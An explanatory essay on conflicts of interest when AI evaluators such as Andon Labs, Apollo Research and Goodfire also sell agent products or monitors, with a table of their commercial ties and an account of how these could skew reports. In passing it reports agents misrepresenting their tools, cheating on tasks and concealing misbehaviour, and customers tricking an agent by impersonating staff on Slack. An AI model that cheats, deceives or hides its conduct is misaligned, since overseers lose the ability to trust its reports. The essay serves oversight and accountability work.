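# Conflicts of interest when AI evaluators also build and sell agent products

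## AI evaluators, agent products and conflicts of interest

An AI evaluator is an organisation outside a lab that tests the lab's models, systems or safety practices and reports the results. A lab here is a company, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, that trains frontier AI models, the most capable of their day. Journalists and lawmakers also call evaluators auditors, assessors or verification organisations, but don't use these terms very consistently.

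Some AI evaluators also use AI agents to run small businesses, or sell software that monitors agents. The labs whose models they test may be suppliers, customers or competitors of those businesses, which creates a conflict of interest. Whether the conflict matters and what to do about it became practical questions in autumn 2026, when labs began giving evaluators access to their internal systems.

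### What an evaluator does

AI evaluators mostly work on evaluations, or evals, which are sets of inputs or tasks, each with a rule for scoring what the model does. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety eval as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than its capabilities. The user in an eval might ask for self-harm instructions, or innocently ask for the right dose of a drug, and the scorer checks whether the answer made harm more or less likely. The lab then uses the scores to decide whether to release a model, which safeguards to include and what the next round of safety training should work on. Anthropic concedes that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evals that somebody built. An outside evaluator does the same kind of work with its own tests and staff, and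 may also examine how the lab monitors its models or responds to incidents.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction, using tools to do things like search the web, write and run code, and send messages. Agents are harder to evaluate because a tester has to follow the whole run, not just the final answer. One of the 17 benchmarks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan, a security company, puts each model through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Somebody had to choose the scenarios and decide when a shortcut counts as cheating. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this means readers cannot check those choices item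 by item and have to rely on Gray Swan's judgement.

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, the finished version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for models that covertly work against their developers, objected to this practice in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while the lab is using an unreleased model internally, and many depend on the lab's own procedures and controls as much as on the model. A tester who sees only the finished model can say little about these earlier risks or the lab's procedures and controls.

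Embedded evaluation is the proposed remedy. Outside staff work inside the lab for a period, with access to internal models, records and employees. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI gives an idea of what this involves, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms. Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
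- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

For the first stage, OpenAI supplies unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, and lets Apollo talk to OpenAI researchers. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

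### Why other people rely on the results

Someone choosing a model for a hospital, or writing rules for hospitals that use one, cannot see most of the information needed to judge whether it is safe. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need a way to verify that the safeguards a lab has promised exist. They propose the approach long used in financial auditing, in which an independent expert examines confidential material and publishes a conclusion that outsiders can use. They argue that publishing everything would not solve the problem, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Taking the lab's word for it is also unattractive, because self-assessment has sometimes gone badly in other industries.

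Anthropic gives much the same reason for its own arrangements. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of the information behind its safety decisions could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so the company shows that information to evaluators and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with everyone else.

This replaces one kind of trust with another, because a reader who cannot inspect the lab cannot fully inspect the evaluator's evidence either. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators typically get access to non-public information through bespoke contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) states that safety claims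 for AI still rest entirely on the companies' own evaluations or on vendors that the companies select. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that labs' participation is mostly voluntary. Companies that deploy AI without having built it also have little access to the evidence, as do their customers. Miriam Vogel, who heads the organisation EqualAI, told Axios that the stakes go well beyond the labs because most people encounter AI through such companies, including banks and social media platforms.

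### What counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as sales or equity, could influence a professional judgement, whether or not it does. The term is not an accusation, since an evaluator can write a good or bad report with or without a serious conflict. An organisation that hears it as an insult will be tempted to deny a conflict it ought to disclose.

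Ethics codes commonly separate actual, potential and perceived conflicts. A conflict is actual when the secondary interest bears on a judgement that someone is making now. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), written by a critic of the field, includes a deliberately silly invented example. Andy and his sister Ann start a lab. Andy gives her his shares, leaves and sets up an evaluator. While he is evaluating the lab, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity. He worries that he will lose the job and any invitation to evaluate the lab again unless his report is glowing. The story is not evidence about real evaluators, but it helps distinguish an actual conflict from misconduct. Andy has an actual conflict as soon as Ann makes the offer, but he commits misconduct only when he decides to write the favourable report.

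A potential conflict of interest is one that would become actual if circumstances changed. Suppose an evaluator sells software for analysing experiment logs, so far only to universities, and tests a lab that has never shown interest in buying it. The conflict would become actual if the lab asked for a quotation, because the evaluator's sales would then depend on the lab's goodwill.

A perceived conflict is one that a reasonable outsider would suspect even though the conflicting interest doesn't exist. Former employment often creates this suspicion. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) gives several examples of what he calls a revolving door between evaluators and the industry, including Page Hedley, the chief executive of Guidelight, who once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. If no shares, pay or promises remain from that job, Hedley gains nothing from going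 easy on OpenAI, but a reader who has seen only the CV may still suspect a conflict. Without a disclosure, outsiders have no good way to tell a perceived conflict from an actual one.

### What evaluators sell

An agent product is anything for sale that is an agent, that agents run, or that customers use to monitor, secure or analyse agents. Some evaluators have much closer ties to this market than others.

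Andon Labs runs businesses with agents; it has put AI models in charge of vending machines and studied how they performed. Apollo Research is one of the firms that sell tools for monitoring or securing agents, and it advertises its product, Watcher, in the menu above its essays on embedded evaluation. Goodfire sells software for analyzing what goes on inside a model. Artificial Analysis, a ranking site, compares models for prospective buyers and also sells benchmarking services to companies, including some whose models it ranks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has no product.

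Ranking sites also belong on this list, though few people yet think of them as safety evaluators. On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a safety index, which its *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents as a way to help users and decision-makers choose a model. The index combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether a model still refuses harmful requests when users try common tricks to get around its refusals. A buyer may well see that score and never read a longer risk assessment.

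One organisation can have several of these lines of business, and nonprofits can have them too. Transluce, for example, is a nonprofit that builds software for analysing agents. An evaluator that sells no products can also have a conflict of interest. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly, told the news site CalMatters that evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate can pose one. In Khari Johnson's article, which ran as Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), she describes evaluators who feel they must be careful because "we want them to let us back in". The remark is second-hand and she named nobody, but a nonprofit that needs access to do its work has that incentive as much as a company does.

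### Why the question became pressing in autumn 2026

In 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability carried out a series of attacks on business and government websites. The chief executives of leading labs then committed to independent outside evaluation. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft publicly called for outside organisations to work inside AI companies. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the leaders wanted to pace the development of frontier AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step, and their companies promised those evaluators employee-like access.

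On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on what that promise should include, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories asked every frontier lab to embed several evaluators with different kinds of expertise and give them the access of highly privileged employees. They wanted evaluators to be free to publish, subject only to a time-limited redaction process, and protected from retaliation over unflattering findings. They also asked that evaluators be meaningfully independent and disclose their conflicts of interest. More than 100 people signed at first, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and by October CalMatters put the number above 200. Some signatories, including the chief executives of Artificial Analysis and Transluce, who signed in a personal capacity, run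 organisations that might have to meet the conditions.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access, and that it was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the access fell short of what Altman had pledged on 12 September. At least two of the evaluators now working inside OpenAI, Apollo and Goodfire, sell agent products.

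Reporters were asking about independence well before that. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR in late September that the field faced questions about its independence and the state of its science. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some critics had by then attacked evaluators for close ties to the effective altruism movement, which has funded much AI safety work. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) revealed that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets.

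Meanwhile, lawmakers have been making policy that relies on evaluators. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the companies with the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate AI audit. In a Carnegie Endowment survey cited by Lost Coast Outpost, roughly three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models. A legal duty to undergo testing would make evaluators more important, since a lab could then cite a favourable report as proof of compliance.

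Most of this argument has been about funders, access and control over publication. The evaluators' own products have had less attention, and better access does not fix the problem they raise, because an evaluator with full access to a lab may still hope to sell it something. A regulator, buyer or board member who receives an evaluator's report has to decide how far to rely on it, and what to require of the evaluator before relying on the next one. To decide, they need to know what the evaluator sells, who buys it and who owns a share of the proceeds. Asking only whether a conflict exists will not help them much, since nearly every evaluator has some secondary interest, if only in keeping its access.

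## Listing an evaluator's commercial interests

A table is the most convenient form for the list, with a row for each evaluator and a column for each kind of interest. Every entry should name the lab involved, if there is one, and give a date and a source. Much of this is easy to find because companies often publicise their products, customers and investors. They disclose less about what their staff own and how much of their income comes from one lab, so completing those entries often requires asking them directly.

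### What to look for

A list of an evaluator's commercial interests starts with its products, which are usually in its website's menu. Paid evaluations count as products, and so does preview software with a waiting list, since the evaluator presumably hopes to sell it. The list also notes, for each product, whether any lab makes something similar. An evaluator that sells a monitor for coding agents competes with a lab that builds a monitor into its own coding agent, and the competition is easy to miss when the two also work together.

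The next step is to find out who buys each product. Suppliers can be listed in the same column as buyers, because an evaluator that runs businesses with agents usually gets the underlying models from a lab.

Investors and equity need separate columns, because an evaluator can own no shares in any lab and still have a lab among its shareholders. The investors column lists those who own part of the evaluator, and the equity column lists shares in labs owned by the evaluator, its staff or their families. Takeover approaches belong in the investors column, even if the evaluator turned them down, since they give its owners some idea of what a lab would pay. For equity, Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* has a useful definition, which covers significant interests that a person has directly or through a spouse or dependant. It sensibly excludes diversified funds from direct equity,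 as almost anybody with a pension owns a little of Microsoft or Google.

Outside ventures are companies that founders, board members and staff have started, advise or help govern. This category also includes founders who have left but kept shares.

The remaining column records dependence on labs for access. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers and reported giving such testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has supported tests of early versions since GPT-4. This dependence matters even if the lab pays the evaluator nothing, because an evaluator that specialises in unreleased models can get them only from the labs that trained them.

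Some cells will have no interest to list, and a label can explain why. "None" should mean that the evaluator has stated it has no such interest. "Not stated" should mean that its public material on its products, evaluations and policies doesn't show whether it has one. Private companies rarely publish their customer lists, so "not stated" isn't a sign of wrongdoing, but it shows readers what to ask about.

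### Andon Labs

Andon Labs is the hardest of these organisations to list because the small company tests models, runs businesses with them and now offers other people the software to do the same. Lukas Petersson and Emil Fröberg founded it in 2023 as Vectorview, according to AI Engineer's *Andon Labs*, a profile from a conference organiser. Axel Backlund became a co-founder later. Petersson is now chief executive, while Fröberg has stepped down from that job but still owns shares. Fröberg's current work therefore belongs on the list, and a reader would have to ask Andon what it is.

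Andon Labs began its evaluation work with dangerous-capability tests for Anthropic, according to an interview with its founders summarised in *The Real-World AI Frontier* (2026). These tests check whether a model could do something seriously harmful, such as removing its own safeguards or running a large phishing campaign. Andon worried most about a less dramatic capability, acquiring money and other resources by running a business. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), which recounts the company's own explanation, reports that Andon wanted to know when an AI could do this. A misaligned model with this ability might spend the proceeds on its own purposes.

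Vending-Bench, which came out of this work, has a model run a simulated vending machine business for a year, over tens of thousands of steps. In the current version, Vending-Bench 2, the model has to negotiate with suppliers and cope with disruptions, and its score is its final bank balance. In a variant called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents compete and can trade, collaborate or start price wars. A safety researcher may see a high score as a warning, while someone who wants to automate a business is more likely to see it as a reason to use the model.

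AI Engineer's profile describes AI labs as Andon Labs' main customers. The company lets customers run its evaluations from their own software and offers to develop custom ones. It does not publish how much each lab pays or what share of its income comes from Anthropic, its earliest known customer.

In 2025 the simulation led to a real shop. In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in the company's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. Andon's staff restocked the shelves, and Andon also acted as the wholesaler, though Claude was not told this. Anthropic called the arrangement a partnership, which doesn't make clear who paid whom. For the list, Andon was an evaluator of Anthropic's model,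 a supplier to the shop and a regular visitor to Anthropic's office, all at the same time.

By August 2025 Andon had seven such machines. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), they stood in the offices of AI companies and others close to the industry, had more than 500 users and had made more than $14,000 in sales. Agents could also pay Andon to place orders or restock. Andon did not name the host companies. The sums are too small to matter much, even to a company of ten people. The hosts' goodwill is probably worth more, since some are frontier labs, and labs are Andon's main customers.

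In April 2026 Andon expanded its experiments by opening a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and a café in Stockholm, each managed by an AI agent. The shop's agent, Luna, runs on Claude and started with $100,000. An SFGate article excerpted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported that about $60,000 remained by September and that revenue was far below the cost of running the model. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café records fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days its AI costs match or exceed its takings. For now, Andon therefore has little reason to flatter anyone for the sake of retail profits, but the two businesses do make it a paying user of the kind of model it tests.

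A less charitable view is that the shops are advertising. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for Andon Market beyond marketing the company behind it. This view became harder to dismiss in September 2026, when Andon announced Pion, the platform on which it runs its own agent businesses. Customers hand a company over to agents that have email, a phone, a bank account and a browser. Pion is still a research preview with a waiting list, and Andon says it is opening the platform to others so that it can run experiments in more industries than it could manage alone. Even so, Andon now has an agent product for other companies, and press coverage of its shops helps to advertise it.

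Pion also fits what Andon tells investors and recruits. Andon's tagline in *Andon Labs*, a page on the website of Y Combinator, the startup investor that accepted it in 2024, is "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". A human in the loop is a person who approves or corrects an agent's decisions, and on the same page Andon calls safety that relies on such people "a mirage". In a job advertisement on Y Combinator's site, Andon predicts that by 2027 the only software anyone needs around an AI model will be the protocols that align and control it. Petersson, Andon's chief, gives executives a similar message. At a June conference, reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Petersson advised companies to let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business to see how close they were to being replaced. Petersson estimated that replacement was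 about two years away for a company like Walmart and five for health care.

None of this means that Andon is careless about safety. Its founders appear to think that businesses without human managers are coming anyway and that somebody should learn to control them first. But Andon's aim, and now its product, depend on agents becoming good enough to trust with a company, so the list should include both.

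### Andon's case for real deployments

Andon argues that real deployments expose failures that simulations miss. If that is right, its shops and vending machines are part of its evaluation work.

Results in simulation had improved quickly. When Andon started building Vending-Bench in late 2024, models could barely carry out a series of actions, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.5, tried to contact the FBI about a supposed hack of its bank account. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to beat the human baseline. But in the real vending machines that summer, according to Andon's report, no agent made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from Andon's staff. One agent, running on the smaller Claude 4 Sonnet, agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Another, running on GPT-5, falsely claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts and repeated the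 claim when questioned.

The best example for Andon's case comes from its agents' conversations with customers on the messaging service Slack, where the agents could at first see only a user's display name. Some customers noticed this, made a profile identical to an Andon employee's and talked the agent into reselling MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody got a laptop, because a person still had to approve each purchase. A simulation would have caught this only if its designer had already thought of two people having the same name, and a designer who had thought of that would presumably have fixed the problem instead.

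Other failures take time to develop. In August 2026 Luna fired a shop worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. A simulation can test memory over thousands of steps, but it's harder to simulate a human employee whose behaviour depends on whether the manager enforces the rules.

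Real deployments, however, are poorly controlled experiments. Many of the office customers were people who work in AI and tried to trick the agents every day, which Andon concedes made the tests somewhat less realistic. One shop and one café are too few to establish how often a failure happens, and nobody can rerun the same month with a different model. A human clerk at Andon Market told *IEEE Spectrum*, in remarks reproduced by Slashdot, that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. It is difficult to tell how much of the shop's performance, good or bad, is due to Luna.

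The examples support testing agents in real businesses, but they don't show that the evaluator has to own the businesses or sell the platform they run on. A retailer could run the shop while Andon studied it. Andon would reply that few retailers would volunteer, which is probably true, and that Pion is its way of finding the ones that will. Andon also accepts that having many unattended businesses would lead to more accidents, and wants strong automated monitoring in place first.

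Andon's newest benchmark tests models on a platform that Andon sells. For Make Me a Million-Bench, which Andon published on 5 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reported that all of them ran on the platform, Pion, and lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. Going by the figures for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude lost about $203 on average and made 11 sales, while Gemini lost about $256 and made one. These results make a platform that runs companies look bad, and Andon deserves credit for publishing them. But when a business on Pion fails, either the model or the platform could be at fault, and Andon, which sells the platform, has to judge which.

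### Apollo Research

Apollo Research used to operate under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles money and legal duties for projects that are not separate organisations. On 20 January 2026, Apollo announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company committed to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders (Apollo Research, 2026). The main reason it gave was that labs and others wanted more of its evaluations and safety research than it thought it could supply as a non-profit. It also expected frontier AI safety to become a large market and intended to help shape it. Apollo advises governments on AI rules too, so the list of its commercial interests should mention that some of those rules could enlarge the market for what it sells.

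To build its products, Apollo raised a seed round, the first substantial investment in a young company. The venture firm 50Y led the round. Apollo named nine other investors:

- Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF, Ocean Investment and Progress Fund
- the individuals Srikar Varadaraj, Sarah Meyohas and Bryan Johnson

Apollo did not give the size of the round or each investor's share. It also matters whether any of these investors own part of a lab, because they would then have a reason to want that lab to look safe.

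The money pays for a product arm that is separate from the research teams and turns their findings into software. Philanthropy still covers part of the governance work and some of the research. The announcement has no detail on how the separation works, such as whether researchers' pay depends on product sales.

The main product is Watcher, a monitoring tool for coding agents. It reads a log of an agent's actions and flags more than twenty kinds of failure, including deception, ignored instructions and dangerous code (Apollo Research, *Apollo x Tailscale*, 2026). A security team can use it to search past activity across an organisation, and a single developer can use it to supervise several agents at once. Apollo launched Watcher in February 2026 with Tailscale, a networking company whose software collects the agents' logs. Apollo plans to let Watcher block harmful actions as well as report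 them.

It is less clear who buys Watcher. In January Apollo Research said it would give priority to "companies at the frontier of AI agent development or usage", which fits both the labs and their larger customers. By November Apollo advertised that Watcher monitored trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) every month at fast-growing agent companies and multinationals. It did not name any of these companies alongside that claim. If one of them is a lab, Apollo is selling to a company whose models it evaluates.

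The labs make tools that compete with Watcher, even if none of them has bought it. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*, the product page for Watcher, also links to two pilots in which Apollo attacked labs' own monitoring systems to find weaknesses. In the pilot it published in July 2026, Apollo tested auto mode, which decides whether Anthropic's coding agent may take its next action. In September Apollo did the same for the automatic review in OpenAI's Codex, and it is now helping OpenAI fix what it found. This work is useful, and a company that builds monitors is well qualified to do it, but Apollo is also finding faults in products that its customers might use instead of its own. Apollo has since moved most of this work into embedded evaluation, which gives it a closer view of the labs' systems.

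Apollo gave its mission some protection in the new company by designating the third and sixth board seats as "mission seats". These are for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats at the time, which gave mission directors one vote in three. They would have two in six if the board grew to that size. They can argue and vote against a sale that would compromise an evaluation, but they can't outvote the other directors, and Apollo did not mention a veto. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. A director who is independent of Apollo and its investors could still have a financial interest in a lab, so the list should record whether Kokotajlo still has any OpenAI equity.

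The new company also had to acquire the research that the non-profit had funded. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property and paid the non-profit that amount. An independent valuation reasonably addresses the worry that investors might get charitable work cheaply, although Apollo did not publish the price. The non-profit's future was still unsettled in January. One possibility was that it would spend its remaining funds supporting the field of evaluations, in which case anyone it funds should list that money too.

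### Goodfire

Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. The AI lab Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so it owns part of a company that now works inside one of Anthropic's competitors.

That competitor is OpenAI, whose *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents Goodfire, like Apollo, METR and Transluce, as an independent assessor of its models and safeguards. Goodfire's role is rather different from the others', though. Under the terms Mowshowitz quoted, its researchers will use Goodfire's own platform to monitor and debug training runs, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work goes on. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, which seems right. A good result would help OpenAI train its models and show other labs what Goodfire's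 platform can do.

OpenAI may have wanted a deal with Goodfire as well as an assessment. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, the talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Goodfire reportedly declined the offer because it thought it could do more good, or at least be more valuable, on its own.

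Goodfire's refusal to sell counts in its favour, because it gave up a great deal of money to stay independent. But its owners also learned that a lab they now assess might pay more than $5 billion for the company, and the lab could make another offer. The talks were private, so the entry should describe them as "reported".

### Gray Swan and Transluce

Gray Swan sells products for securing agents and also publishes the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes public scores for how often agents cheat. The tracker may help sell those products, because reading about misbehaving agents can lead a company to look for protection. The list also needs a column for outside ventures. For example, in August 2024 OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist and Gray Swan co-founder, was joining its board. Anyone who uses the tracker to compare OpenAI with other labs should know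 about that connection and check whether Kolter still has both roles and a stake in Gray Swan.

Transluce has fewer commercial interests to list. It is a non-profit, so it has no shareholders, and it states that it owns no equity in AI developers. It makes a product, Docent, which helps users analyse what their agents have done, and its policy allows it to take money from labs for products or evaluations. It had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy, on 3 November 2026. It may also accept computing credits from labs. Most of its ties to labs are through donations, because employees of Anthropic and OpenAI personally gave a substantial part of its 2025 revenue.

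### Former staff: the case of Mechanize

Mechanize is a harder case. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett started it in 2025 after working at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where labs can train agents, and its stated goal is to automate work.

Mechanize doesn't get its own row because it sells training material and does not present itself as an independent evaluator. Its connection to Epoch could belong in Epoch's row, under outside ventures. That depends on whether Mechanize's founders were planning the company while they still worked on Epoch's benchmarks, whether they kept any role at Epoch, and whether Epoch or its current staff own shares in Mechanize. It also depends on whether the founders know unpublished test questions, which would be valuable to a company that sells training material to labs.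 If the answer to all of these is no, the connection is only a former job and can come off the list at the end of the look-back period, the span of past time that a disclosure rule covers.

### The completed list

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Organisation | Products | Customers and suppliers | Investors | Equity in labs | Outside ventures and roles | Dependence on labs for access |
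|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andon Labs | Evaluations; Pion; vending machines, shop and café | Mainly AI labs; amounts not stated. Its agents run on labs' models | Y Combinator; full list not stated | Not stated | Former chief executive still owns shares; current work not stated | Has run machines in labs' offices |
| Apollo Research | Evaluations; Watcher, which overlaps with labs' own monitors | Watcher's customers not named | 50Y and nine others; amounts not stated | Not stated | Mission director once worked at OpenAI | Early model versions; embedded at OpenAI |
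| Goodfire | Interpretability platform | Works for OpenAI; payment not stated | Anthropic, among others; reported OpenAI takeover approach | Not stated | Employs a former OpenAI researcher; any remaining ties not stated | Embedded at OpenAI |
| Gray Swan | Agent security products | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Co-founder joined OpenAI's board in 2024 | Not stated |
| Transluce | Docent | Docent's customers not stated; no paid evaluations | None, as a non-profit; lab employees donate | None held by the organisation | Not stated | Embedded at OpenAI; may accept computing credits |

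## Tracing how those interests could affect reports, choice of tests and dealings with labs

To work out what harm the listed interests could do, an assessor has to consider how each could change what the evaluator writes, which tests it runs or how it deals with a lab. Some have no plausible effect. For example, it is hard to see how the takings of Andon's café in Stockholm could affect any report. Others could affect the work in more than one way, and not always in the lab's favour.

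### Reports

An evaluator can usually make a lab look better or worse without falsifying anything, because there are usually several honest ways to present a result. In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and tried to estimate its time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, so the estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating. Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, and counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. An evaluator could have published only the lowest figure to reassure people, or only the highest to attract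 attention.

Evaluators have just as much room for judgment in their conclusions. METR observed that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. Because OpenAI had noticed the behaviour and told METR about it, METR took this as a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch something worse. It added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. That argument is reasonable, but another evaluator could have reported the same observations under a headline about an OpenAI model hiding its misbehaviour. METR gave its reasoning, so readers can disagree with it. When an evaluator gives only a conclusion, readers can't tell whether mild wording reflects mild evidence or a wish to keep the lab happy.

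An evaluator that sells protection against misbehaving agents has the opposite incentive, to make misbehaviour sound common and dangerous. It can do this by opening a report with the most alarming transcript and giving the failure rate only later.

Delay is harder to spot because labs often have a good reason to ask for it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before findings are published. This is normal in computer security, where publishing a flaw early can help attackers. But a wait of a few weeks can also leave customers without the report at a model's launch, when they most need it, and an evaluator that hopes for more work from the lab may not object. An evaluator could also hold back a finding until it has its own product ready to address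 the problem. Readers can check for both kinds of delay if the report gives the dates when the evaluator finished testing, told the lab and published.

Results that an evaluator leaves out are the hardest to notice. Sometimes the evaluator has no choice. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating labs gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information. METR wrote each lab a private report, and the labs approved what non-public information it could disclose before it wrote the public version. Readers know about this process but not what information they missed because of it. An evaluator with a commercial interest has a second reason to leave things out, and readers usually cannot tell which reason explains a gap.

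### Choice of tests

An evaluator can influence its results by choosing what to test for. One that sells a tool for catching deceptive agents has a reason to study deception rather than, say, bad medical advice, because finding deceptive agents helps it sell the tool.

Apollo is the obvious example of an evaluator whose research overlaps with its product, since it studies covert subversion and sells Watcher, which flags deception. The overlap is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because an honest specialist would have it too. Apollo was already working with OpenAI on scheming, its term for models covertly subverting their developers, before it launched Watcher. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that their joint projects included stress tests of training meant to prevent scheming. It also reports their finding that, as training progresses, models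 can increasingly favour what a grader seems to want over what users ask for. Apollo's expertise probably explains both its tests and its product.

The larger danger may be the effect on the field as a whole. If the best-funded evaluators are those that sell monitoring, failures that a monitor can catch will get more attention than risks for which nobody sells a product. This could happen even if every report were accurate.

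An evaluator could favour a customer or partner by leaving its model out of a comparison, testing it in a more flattering configuration or picking scenarios that it handles well. This is especially worrying for rankings with private test items, such as Gray Swan's. Outsiders can at least check whether every lab faced the same tests, and whether the evaluator dropped or reweighted any after an important customer did badly.

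Labs also influence which tests evaluators run. OpenAI describes its work with outside testers as open-ended, with each team using its own methods to reach a claim about a particular capability. In September it also named four areas that it wants outside assessors to work on, though an evaluator may have a lot of freedom within them. In METR's current pilot, whose terms Mowshowitz quoted, METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run. If an evaluator has not tested something important, the cause could be its own interests, the lab's preferences or a lack of time, so it helps to know who proposed the scope and what they ruled out.

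### Dealings with labs

A lab can be an evaluator's customer, supplier, source of access and competitor, sometimes all at once. It can decline to renew a contract, raise the price of the model that the evaluator's own agents run on, or withdraw that model. The evaluator also has a less obvious reason to be lenient, because its own business looks more attractive when the model its agents run on looks reliable. Andon has this incentive with Claude, which runs its shop in San Francisco.

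A lab can refuse an evaluator's next request for access to an unreleased model, and that possibility may affect the evaluator's behaviour long before it writes a report. The evaluator might accept a narrower scope than it needs, raise a problem privately instead of publishing it, or keep quiet about a law the lab opposes. Telling a lab about a problem privately is often the quickest way to get it fixed, so this is a concern only when the public never hears about the problem.

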